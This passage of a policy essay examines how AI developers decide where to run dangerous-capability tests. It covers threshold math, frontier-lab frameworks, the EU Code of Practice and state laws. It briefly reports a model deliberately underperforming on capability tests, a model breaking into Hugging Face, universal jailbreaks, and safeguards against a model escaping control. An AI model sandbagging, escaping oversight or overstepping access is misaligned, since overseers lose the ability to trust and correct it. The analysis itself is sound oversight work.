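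Medical experience suggests that people don't find this intuitive. In the studies reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues, most physicians would not treat a patient for tuberculosis unless the probability of disease was at least 20% to 50%. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and of the treatment put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. One possible explanation in the review is that clinicians give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. AI developers could have a similar bias, since the drawbacks of an unnecessary safeguard are immediate and the harm it might prevent is uncertain. But the calculations could omit things that matter to clinicians, such as pressure on a hospital's resources, so the gap may not be entirely due to error.

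How near a model must be to a threshold to justify testing also depends on the severity of the harm. In another study in the review, doctors considered hypothetical patients who had HIV and might have tuberculosis. For an unstable hospital patient, the doctors' choices implied that a particular test was worth doing when the probability of tuberculosis was between 0.08% and 23%. For a stable one, the range was 8.2% to 97%. At a probability of 5%, a doctor following these figures would test the unstable patient but not the stable one. Similarly, two risk domains where a model is equally likely to cross a threshold can deserve very different amounts of testing if one could lead to far worse harm.

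The calculation also implies that once p is high enough, a developer should stop testing for that threshold, put the safeguards in place, and move its experts to the next decision. Anthropic did roughly this for biological weapons, adopting the safeguards while still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers also put safeguards in place first and continue detailed testing during a limited release.

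The eight-week laboratory trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a negative result would be weak evidence that a model was below the threshold. Suppose that a doubling would count as crossing the threshold, and that the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm. A negative result would then multiply the odds of a crossing by 0.64/0.95, or about two-thirds. A developer that put the probability of a crossing at 50% before the trial would lower it to about 40%, and one that started at 5% would lower it to about 3.4%. Neither could drop its safeguards if doing so required a probability below 1%. A positive result could have changed the decision of a developer without safeguards, if it had arrived before newer models did.

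The upper limit can move, because testers can often choose a different cut-off score. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that Pauker and Kassirer's method leads to too little testing if it treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, because many tests produce a score and the best cut-off depends on the probability before testing. In the example, the test is worthless when p is 5%. Suppose that a lower cut-off would raise its sensitivity to 0.95 and reduce its specificity to 0.8. The expected loss from following the test would be 0.2375 for safeguards and 0.25 for missed crossings, compared with 1 for safeguards in every case, so the test would be worth about 0.51. A developer should therefore check whether a different cut-off would make a test useful before rejecting it.

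### Whether anyone knows p

The calculation requires a probability that no test measures directly, so a developer has to infer it from earlier results, expert opinion and the performance of similar models. These inputs may understate the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

Defenders can reply that the estimate doesn't have to be precise. The free test in the example is worth running if the true figure is anywhere between 0.06% and 4.6%, a range of more than seventyfold. If a developer estimates 0.5%, the true figure could be seven times higher or lower and the test would still be worthwhile. This reply is weaker for expensive tests. If a test costs half as much as the safeguards, the range is only about threefold.

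Doubt about p is also a reason to test. Suppose a developer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.02% or 2%. For this decision, it should use the average, 1.01%. That puts the domain almost exactly at the decision point, though many people would call it far from the threshold because one of the two plausible estimates is tiny. A developer can treat a domain as far away only if it is confident that the higher estimate is wrong.

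Where a developer has tested also affects how well it can judge a model's danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) represents danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. A developer's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that its tests detect. If tests detect danger at a modest rate along the whole scale, the chance of never noticing that models have crossed the threshold is just under 10%. If testing becomes very weak beyond level 6, this chance rises to about 40%, because the developer has fewer chances to catch later models that are well over the threshold. But if the developer tests heavily only beyond level 6, it tracks danger poorly as it rises and discovers the crossing late. The paper recommends balancing tests near the current frontier with tests of more severe dangers. Its figures are illustrative,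 but they are a reason not to concentrate all the tests just around the threshold.

Since p changes as models improve, a developer must also decide when to test again. The same theory can be used to set the interval between tests if the loss from acting on a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error. Zhang and Esposito find that, when sampling error is small, the best interval is √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of a round of testing, κ is the weight given to errors, and q is how fast the measured quantity drifts. The developer should therefore wait twice as long between rounds if each round costs four times as much, and half as long if the drift is four times as fast. Fixed triggers, such as Anthropic's old 4x and six-month rules, are a simpler precaution.

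### Whether anyone can state C and L

None of the frameworks described above quantifies the cost of safeguards or the loss if a model crosses a threshold without them. Anthropic says only that it adopted its protections for the weapons threshold at "reasonable costs" to the company. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each risk report to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but provides no common unit for comparing them.

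L is the harder of the two to estimate. Capability assessments measure what models can do, not the risk itself, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. A model that can help a novice make a weapon does no harm unless someone tries and gets past the other obstacles. If a successful attack would cause a loss of 10,000 units and an unguarded crossing has a 1% chance of leading to one, L is 100. A tenfold error in that probability would move the decision point to 0.1% or 10%. Even in medicine, where there are data on deaths from both disease and treatment, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to determine the threshold for treatment.

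The best reply is that a developer's choice about safeguards implies an answer even if the developer declines to give one. A company that adds safeguards only when it thinks a crossing is 20% likely is behaving as though the harm from an unguarded crossing would be just five times the burden of the safeguards. That ratio looks far too low for mass-casualty weapons, and writing it down makes this easier to see. The calculation needs only the ratio of L to C, and rough estimates are enough to rule out many choices of where to test.

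Safeguards also prevent only a share e of the harm, so they are worth having when p exceeds C/(eL). Safeguards that stop half the harm would move the decision point in the example from 1% to 2%, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about L.

Expected cost may also be the wrong measure for a catastrophe. The example treats a guaranteed cost of 1 as equivalent to a 1% chance of losing 100, although society might be unable to recover from the larger loss. Stephenson, who works on forecasts of extreme hazards, derives the variance of the total loss as well as its expected value, so a decision-maker can consider how bad the worst outcomes could be. Someone especially averse to catastrophe would want safeguards at a lower probability of loss, so the most valuable tests would be those near that lower probability.

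I think the more serious problem is that the developer pays for the safeguards while other people would bear most of the harm.

If a company expects to bear only a tenth of L, its own decision point is 10% instead of 1%, and the test in the example seems worthless to it whenever p is below about 0.7%. If p is 0.5%, the company would see no reason to test, although the test would be worth about 0.35 to society. The stakes for a company can be high, as with the pause that GovAI describes in the first version of Anthropic's policy.

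Defenders of concentrated testing can accept this and keep the method, as long as the company bases its calculation on losses to society and publishes it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, would have evaluators name the decisions their results inform and the outcomes that would trigger specific actions. An outsider could then see what probability the company was willing to accept, though not whether its estimate of p was honest.

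### Results with more than one use

The example covers only one decision, whether to add safeguards to one model, but test results have other uses. Anthropic hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Bova and colleagues note that organisations also test to learn why systems are becoming more dangerous, predict new risks and study ways to reduce them. An uplift trial can also show whether cheaper tests measure the right thing, which is useful for every later model given those tests.

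A test can also show that a model's safeguards don't work. SecureBio's finding about refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra was useful whether or not the model had crossed a capability threshold.

The reply is to add up the value of a result over all the decisions it could affect. *From More to Better* similarly argues that an evaluation has a clear enough role if it helps developers find and fix a weakness, even if it doesn't determine whether a product launches. As a practical step, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers run uplift trials periodically to assess risk across the whole field and then apply the findings to representative models.

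This makes the argument more accurate but weaker as a reason for skipping tests. Almost any test might teach somebody something, so a developer that counts every conceivable use could justify running nearly all of them. The rule still excludes some tests if the developer has to name in advance a decision and a result that would change it. The developer would then struggle to justify a tenth biology quiz for a model that already has the relevant safeguards, but could easily justify a trial that checks whether such quizzes predict success in a laboratory.

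### Domains that share a model and its safeguards

Treating each risk domain separately can lead to the wrong decision when one safeguard protects several of them. Better security against theft of a model's weights, for example, reduces the risk from both biological weapons and cyberattacks. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and covers five domains, each with a 0.3% chance that the model crosses the safety threshold and a loss of 100 if it does. The expected loss in any one domain is 0.3, which is less than the safeguard costs, but the total is 1.5, so the developer should buy it.

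A result in one domain can also change a decision in another. If a model does unexpectedly well on cyberattack tests because its general reasoning has improved, it is also more likely to have crossed the biology threshold. A developer that values each test only for the decisions it could change in its own domain will therefore run too few tests.

Limited staff also connect decisions about different domains. Zhang and Esposito consider a company that has two faults but can repair only one. Finding out which fault is worse is valuable even if the company already knows that both need attention. Similarly, a developer whose engineers can build only one new safeguard before release may need to compare two domains, even though both are past their decision points and neither would justify a test by itself.

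Value-of-information theory can account for all of this, since a developer can add up the losses in every domain and consider the safeguards together. But the developer then has to estimate how the domains are related, as well as p, C and L for each. Sending experts to whichever domain's score is closest to its threshold is much simpler, but in the security example it would miss the safeguard that was worth adopting.

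## The view that every domain needs a minimum of testing

A developer that assigns its experts only to domains near a threshold has to be right about which domains are far from one. Under baseline coverage, it would do a minimum of testing in every risk domain, including those it believed were far from a threshold.

### Small risks and neglected domains

Suppose a developer skips testing in ten domains because it thinks a new model has only a 0.5% chance of having crossed the threshold in each. If these chances are independent, the probability that the developer misses at least one crossing is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%.

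The chances probably aren't independent, because better general reasoning helps a model with biology, chemistry and programming. In the extreme case, where a model crosses either all ten thresholds or none, the chance of any crossing is only 0.5%, but if that happened the developer would miss ten crossings at once. The expected number of crossings is 0.05 whether or not the chances are independent.

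Value-of-information theory supports running a cheap test in every domain, but not an expensive one such as an uplift trial. The free test in the earlier example is worth about 0.35 in a domain where the chance of a crossing is 0.5%, so running it in ten such domains is worth about 3.5, compared with 0.74 in a single domain at its decision point. However, a test that costs half as much as the safeguards isn't worth running when the chance of a crossing is below about 0.7%.

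A developer that stops testing a domain stops collecting evidence that could correct its estimate of the risk, even if the model has improved a great deal. In the example, a positive result would raise the probability of a crossing from 0.5% to about 7%, far above the decision point of 1%, and a negative result would lower it to about 0.1%. Over time, the developer's worst errors are likely to be in the domains it has neglected.

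A developer can't rely on biology tests alone to judge a model's ability in chemistry, even if the two usually improve together, because a company can train a model heavily in one subject. A jump in biology scores suggests that chemistry has improved too, but doesn't show by how much, so it is a reason to recheck every domain, starting with those the developer tested longest ago.

### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

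OpenAI has published its rule for choosing which domains to test regularly. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category" if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
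- **Net new:** people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Three categories qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these whenever a deployment falls within the framework's scope. It puts five other capabilities in weaker "research categories":

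- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats
- carrying out long sequences of harmful actions without human direction
- autonomous replication, in which a model survives, resists shutdown and acquires resources by itself
- sandbagging, or deliberately performing differently on safety tests
- undermining safeguards.

For these domains, OpenAI promises to study the threats, develop better measurements and share summaries where feasible. It does not set capability thresholds for them or commit to testing every new model.

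The "measurable" criterion can leave out a risk because nobody has a good test for it yet. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a threshold without a test would be hard to apply. It plans to improve its measurements but gives no deadline, so a severe risk could remain a research subject while models improve.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research list in April 2025. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The first two points are good reasons to think a model is unlikely to cross the threshold. But the loss from a nuclear attack could be so large that even a small probability could justify a test that takes few resources.

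OpenAI uses biological tests to stand in for chemical ones. This matters less once a model has passed the lower biological threshold, because OpenAI then applies safeguards to the whole biological and chemical category. The substitution is more of a problem at the higher threshold, because OpenAI's definition of that threshold gives only biological examples.

### Which developers tested which domains

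In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had disclosed about testing their leading models. A dash in the table means the comparison lists no such test.

| Developer and model | Biological | Chemical | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
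| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes, without details | Yes, without details | Yes | — | — |
| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6 and Alibaba Qwen3-Max | — | — | — | — | — |

Even developers that tested a lot did little chemical testing. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, internally or through outside testers, and all the weapons tests listed for GPT-5 concern biology. Google DeepMind and xAI both used chemistry questions from a multiple-choice test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Google DeepMind's experts also asked open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, but the comparison lists no chemical ones. Meta reported expert-designed evaluations for these kinds of weapons but did not explain its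 methods.

These entries record what developers disclosed, so a developer may have run tests it did not report. They also describe models from 2025, and Anthropic later had two experts red-team its Mythos Preview model on chemical weapons.

A "yes" can also mean very different amounts of testing. To test cyberattack capability, Anthropic used 23 private challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, while xAI used a set of knowledge questions and a standard set of hacking tasks.

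### The EU's four required risks

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) is the closest thing to a legal minimum. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, which presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

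A company that signs the Code must assess each covered model for four risks:

1. enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
2. loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
3. enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
4. harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

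The company must also look for other systemic risks, and it cannot drop any of the four because it believes the model is far from dangerous. For each risk, it must run state-of-the-art evaluations that include open-ended testing, work out how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity. It must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, although it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. During development, it runs lighter tests at chosen points and can expand the assessment if the results are worrying.

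The Code's required list covers several risks that OpenAI does not track: nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomous replication (under loss of control), and manipulation. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. But the Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one risk and does not expressly require separate tests for each. A developer could argue that biological tests are enough, though a regulator could reply that they are not appropriate for a chemical or nuclear risk.

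### The lighter path for similarly safe models

Under the Code, a developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must know the reference model well, so it will usually choose one of its own. The reference must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

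- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on lightweight tests of both general ability and abilities relevant to the risk. The developer can disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, and has no other reason, to suggest that the risk is materially greater.

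The developer then does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updated report otherwise required every six months for its most capable models. If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

This is much stricter than Anthropic's old rule, which allowed a model's effective compute to grow almost 4x before its next full assessment. The required tests of relevant abilities would also identify a model with modest general ability but specialised training in virology.

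The rule is weaker for reference models released before July 2025. They can qualify without thorough testing, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to believe their risks are unacceptable. A developer is unlikely to have found such grounds in a domain that nobody has examined.

### How binding the Code is in late 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a company that does not sign must comply in another way. The Commission also draws on the Code when it judges those alternatives, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's own text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that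 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

The Code was still in use in late October 2026, when the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret one of the Code's commitments. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

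Enforcing the minimum may be difficult. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. Uuk describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, arguing that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. GovAI finds that evaluations are hard to compare even for biological weapons, which developers test for more than other weapons, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

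### What a useful minimum would contain

A useful minimum would divide the EU's four risks more finely, with separate tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In each domain, the developer would run an automated test that current models can still improve on. A specialist would then spend a day or two looking for dangerous abilities it missed. For nuclear weapons, the Code mentions tests that stand in for classified material, but a developer would probably need a government's help to check whether those tests are any good.

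These tests mean little if the model refuses to answer or lacks tools that an attacker would have. Under the Code's sensible standard for elicitation, testers should be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. Much of this work, such as preparing a version of the model that rarely refuses, needs to be done only once for all domains.

The developer would repeat the tests on every new frontier model, after any major change to a released one, and at least every six months on its most capable model. Testing at least every six months would catch gains from better prompts and tools.

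It would also randomly choose a few models and domains each year that had passed the cheap tests, and assess them intensively. Regulators in other fields use random inspections for similar reasons. These checks would provide the evidence missing from OpenAI's procedure, which does not schedule deep dives on models with low scores.

A few random checks would probably expose a screen's flaws only if they were serious. Suppose an intensive assessment always recognises when a case is over the threshold. If 20% of the cases the screen cleared were over the threshold, four random checks would have a 59% chance of finding at least one. If the share were 5%, the chance would be 19%. Five developers that each ran four checks and pooled the results would raise that 19% chance to 64%, so sharing results would be valuable, provided the developers use similar screens.

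### What the minimum would cost

There is little public evidence on how much staff time testing takes, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and tests each in ten domains. Suppose also that the basic tests take five person-days per domain and an intensive assessment takes 50 (five people for two weeks). If the basic tests have a specificity of 95%, they would raise about two false alarms a year, each requiring an intensive assessment.

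| Work | Calculation | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tests | 4 models × 10 domains × 5 days | 200 |
| False alarms | 2 × 50 days | 100 |
| Random checks | 4 × 50 days | 200 |
| Total | | 500 |

At 220 working days a year, this is a little over two person-years. Running a separate laboratory trial for each of four models in each of four domains could take more than sixty person-years.

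The Code sets a higher standard than these basic tests. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Testing four models a year would take 960 person-days, or more than four person-years, if three people worked full time for 20 days on each of the four required risks for each model.

The tests themselves would be an additional expense. METR estimates that existing biology tests cost $0.4 million to $2.9 million each. At that rate, ten new sets of questions would cost $4 million to $29 million. Developers could share this expense and use existing tests in some domains, but they would have to replace questions that became too easy.

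### Whether thin coverage does harm

Critics of baseline coverage worry that a weak test will reassure people more than it should. Suppose a developer thinks its test has a sensitivity of 80%, but poor elicitation has reduced the true figure to 30%. If the chance that a model has crossed the safety threshold in a domain starts at 0.5%, the developer would think a negative result had lowered it to 0.1%, when the correct figure is 0.37%. The error is large but does not change the decision, because the developer would not have added safeguards even at 0.5%.

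The same mistake is more dangerous near a threshold. If the chance starts at 2%, the developer should have safeguards. After a negative result, it might remove them because it would think the chance had fallen to 0.4%, when the correct figure is about 1.5%. A developer can prevent this by never treating a negative basic test as a reason to remove safeguards or cancel an intensive assessment.

Even under that rule, a developer's claim to have "tested for all major risks" could still mislead outsiders. The developer should therefore publish how much time it spent on each domain, how it elicited the model's abilities, and which dangers its tests could have missed. Where no reasonable test exists, it should report a gap instead of a low score.

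False alarms could also undermine the scheme. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a safe model has a 40% chance of failing at least one. In domains where a model has a 0.5% chance of having crossed the threshold, about 13 in 14 alarms would be false, and staff might start to dismiss them. A second cheap test that fails for different reasons could remove many of these alarms before experts get involved, but it would also miss some real crossings.

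The most serious objection to a minimum is that experts are scarce. A virologist can do little to test for nuclear risks, so some of the extra work would go to people who would not otherwise test biology. But the same engineers prepare models and check results in every domain, and 500 person-days is about a quarter of a nine-person team's year. If this work delayed the assessment of a model close to the biological threshold, the minimum could do more harm than good.

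The developer could reduce this risk by limiting baseline work and postponing the random checks first when an urgent assessment needs the same people. The basic tests would then take 200 person-days, or about a tenth of the team's time. The developer would have to make up the postponed checks later, since some model will nearly always be close to a threshold.

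## The view that outsiders should judge which models are near

Even if a developer runs some tests in every risk domain, it still decides what the results mean and whether to look further. Some critics object to a company making these decisions alone, because it can avoid an intensive assessment and release its model sooner by concluding that the model is far from a threshold. They want someone who gains nothing from an early release to make that judgement, or at least to check it.

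### Why honesty is not enough

The case for outsiders holds even if companies are honest. In the earlier example, a company that bears only a tenth of the harm has a decision point of 10%, compared with 1% for society. If the company and an outsider agree that the model has a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, the outsider will want safeguards that the company would prefer to skip.

A company's record of judgements will also look better than it is. Intensive assessments can reveal its false alarms, but not the dangerous models that it wrongly judged to be far from a threshold and never assessed.

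Anthropic accepts much of this argument for the industry as a whole. It writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether those developers' safety arguments are adequate. But it hasn't given any outsider that power over its own releases.

### Where the frameworks leave room for judgement

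Several phrases in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks determine how much testing a model gets, and the companies interpret all of them.

| Question | Wording | Who answers | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI's framework cover this deployment? | "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold | OpenAI; its Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases | The framework requires no tests |
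| Has the model crossed a threshold? | "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's advice | No new safeguards |
| Does the model need a deep dive? | The group may "recommend no further action" after low scores | The group | Testing ends |
| Should outsiders test its capabilities? | "If we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing" | OpenAI | No outside evaluation |
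| Does a new public model need its own risk analysis? | "significantly more capable", as Anthropic determines | Anthropic | The model waits for the next regular report |

Some of this discretion is useful, because a holistic judgement allows the advisory group to disregard a flawed test and can lead to more caution as well as less. But even if automated tests indicate that a model may have reached the higher, Critical threshold, the group still chooses when to request a deep dive.

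The previous version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework said that qualified third parties would audit the company's evaluations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that quotes this version, says that OpenAI ignored the commitment and calls the new wording "weaker but more honest".

OpenAI makes these decisions one after another, so small errors can add up. Suppose a model is near a threshold, and OpenAI has an 80% chance of making the cautious choice at each of four points: whether the framework covers the model, whether its scores are worrying, whether to order a deep dive, and whether to invite outsiders. If the errors are independent, outsiders will test the model only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). In practice the errors would overlap, because the same people would read the same evidence, so the figure would be between 41% and 80%.

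### GPT-4.1: what counts as a frontier model

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models that it said outperformed some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. It did not publish a system card, the safety report that normally accompanies its models. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson says GPT-4.1 would not get one because it "is not a frontier model".

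This is a sensible answer if the company has already tested a more capable model in the same domains, but it depends on what "frontier" means. In the framework it published the next day, OpenAI commits to applying its testing rules to every frontier model it plans to release externally. It gives o1 and o3 as examples but does not define the term.

The encyclopedia entry *GPT 4.1* records that two outside teams, one led by Owain Evans of Oxford University and the other at the security startup SplxAI, later found independent evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than the older GPT-4o. When the model came to ChatGPT, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that it scored 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), behind o3, and 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people.

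These results concern how GPT-4.1 behaves, not how much it could help someone build a weapon, so none of them suggests that it was near a capability threshold. OpenAI may well have been right, but the critics' better point is that outsiders had little evidence to check this for themselves without a system card.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: what the rule meant

The second dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as the first to reach the High threshold for cyberattack. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required. This dispute had legal consequences because a California law, SB 53, had made such commitments binding in January, as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

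The missing safeguards were meant to stop a misaligned model from escaping human control inside the company. OpenAI's framework lists them as a requirement for large-scale internal use of any model at the High cyber threshold, and that list does not mention autonomy. But in describing the risk, OpenAI refers to models that can bypass its technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the wording ambiguous and says the company meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities.

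Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is very critical of the company, gives OpenAI some support on this point. It had noted that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". The Midas Project's other objection, that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model if it was unclear, is harder to answer.

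The parties also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown this in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the advisory group, had confirmed the result. Yet the company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy. It also wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

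Outside tests gave mixed results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, it solved none of the challenges. Without an agreed threshold, neither result could settle whether the model was near one.

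The interpretation mattered in practice because OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only after the fact, would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on those risks, though it thought the monitoring suggested the model had a low propensity for misalignment. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI used its discretion cautiously elsewhere in the same release, applying the protections against misuse without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High cyber threshold. In the disputed case, the company wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the proxy tests and judged the results, though its caution on cyber risk suggests that it does not always interpret its rules in its own favour.

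### The Hugging Face breach: what the company didn't know

OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is stronger evidence that a developer can misjudge its own system. Outsiders might also have missed this case. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident did not trigger California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

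In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. These changes would give the state more information about unreleased models, but OpenAI did not ask for outsiders to judge how close those models were to a threshold.

### What outsiders do now

Outsiders could test a model, comment on a company's conclusions, or decide whether it must test further. At present they mostly do the first two, usually at the company's invitation.

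Government institutes and private evaluators already find important weaknesses in models. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex, meaning one that works on many different requests. With up to 200 attempts at each request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. In a separate campaign on earlier models, OpenAI's red-teamers spent 1,375 hours and found six complete universal jailbreaks, or one for every 229 hours. The comparison is rough because the models and requests differed, but OpenAI observed that more skilled groups succeeded faster.

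Jailbreaks show whether safeguards work, but they do not measure how near a model is to a threshold. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on capability questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. This finding is more relevant to nearness because developers use questions of this kind to screen models.

Anthropic instead plans to have outsiders review its reasoning. A reviewer receives a risk report with only legally necessary redactions and, within 30 days, publishes a commentary on the report's evidence, analysis and conclusions. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer. Reviewers must protect confidential information but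 can otherwise publish their criticisms.

These are good rules for independence, but Anthropic is required to follow them only in limited circumstances. A full review is compulsory if both the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The trust can also request a review. If Anthropic mistakenly concludes that a model is below the threshold, no review of that conclusion is automatically required.

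The review also comes late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, normally after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The company hopes to eventually complete the review before the board and trust see the report. Reviewers cannot require Anthropic to run another test, though they can embarrass the company.

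Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so reviewers could catch a missing report but would not assess whether Anthropic was right to call a model far from a threshold.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance and protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

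*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies powers to verify their claims. The verification part is less developed. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its own framework, and Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

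New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so independent researchers may never see them. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

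Both laws mainly hold a company to the framework it has written. If the company promises to test any deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, and finds no such chance, it has arguably kept its promise. A state could pursue a company that misrepresented its evidence, but would find it harder to pursue one that was merely too optimistic. The laws could encourage vague frameworks, because a company is more likely to break a precise rule.

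New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that it was dropped after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. Illinois has since become the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in January 2028. The auditors will check whether developers comply with their own frameworks, so they could find that a company skipped a promised test, but they would not necessarily question a judgement that the framework leaves to the company.

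PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside the companies building the most advanced models. This could bring outsiders closer to decisions about which models are near safety thresholds.

### The developers' case

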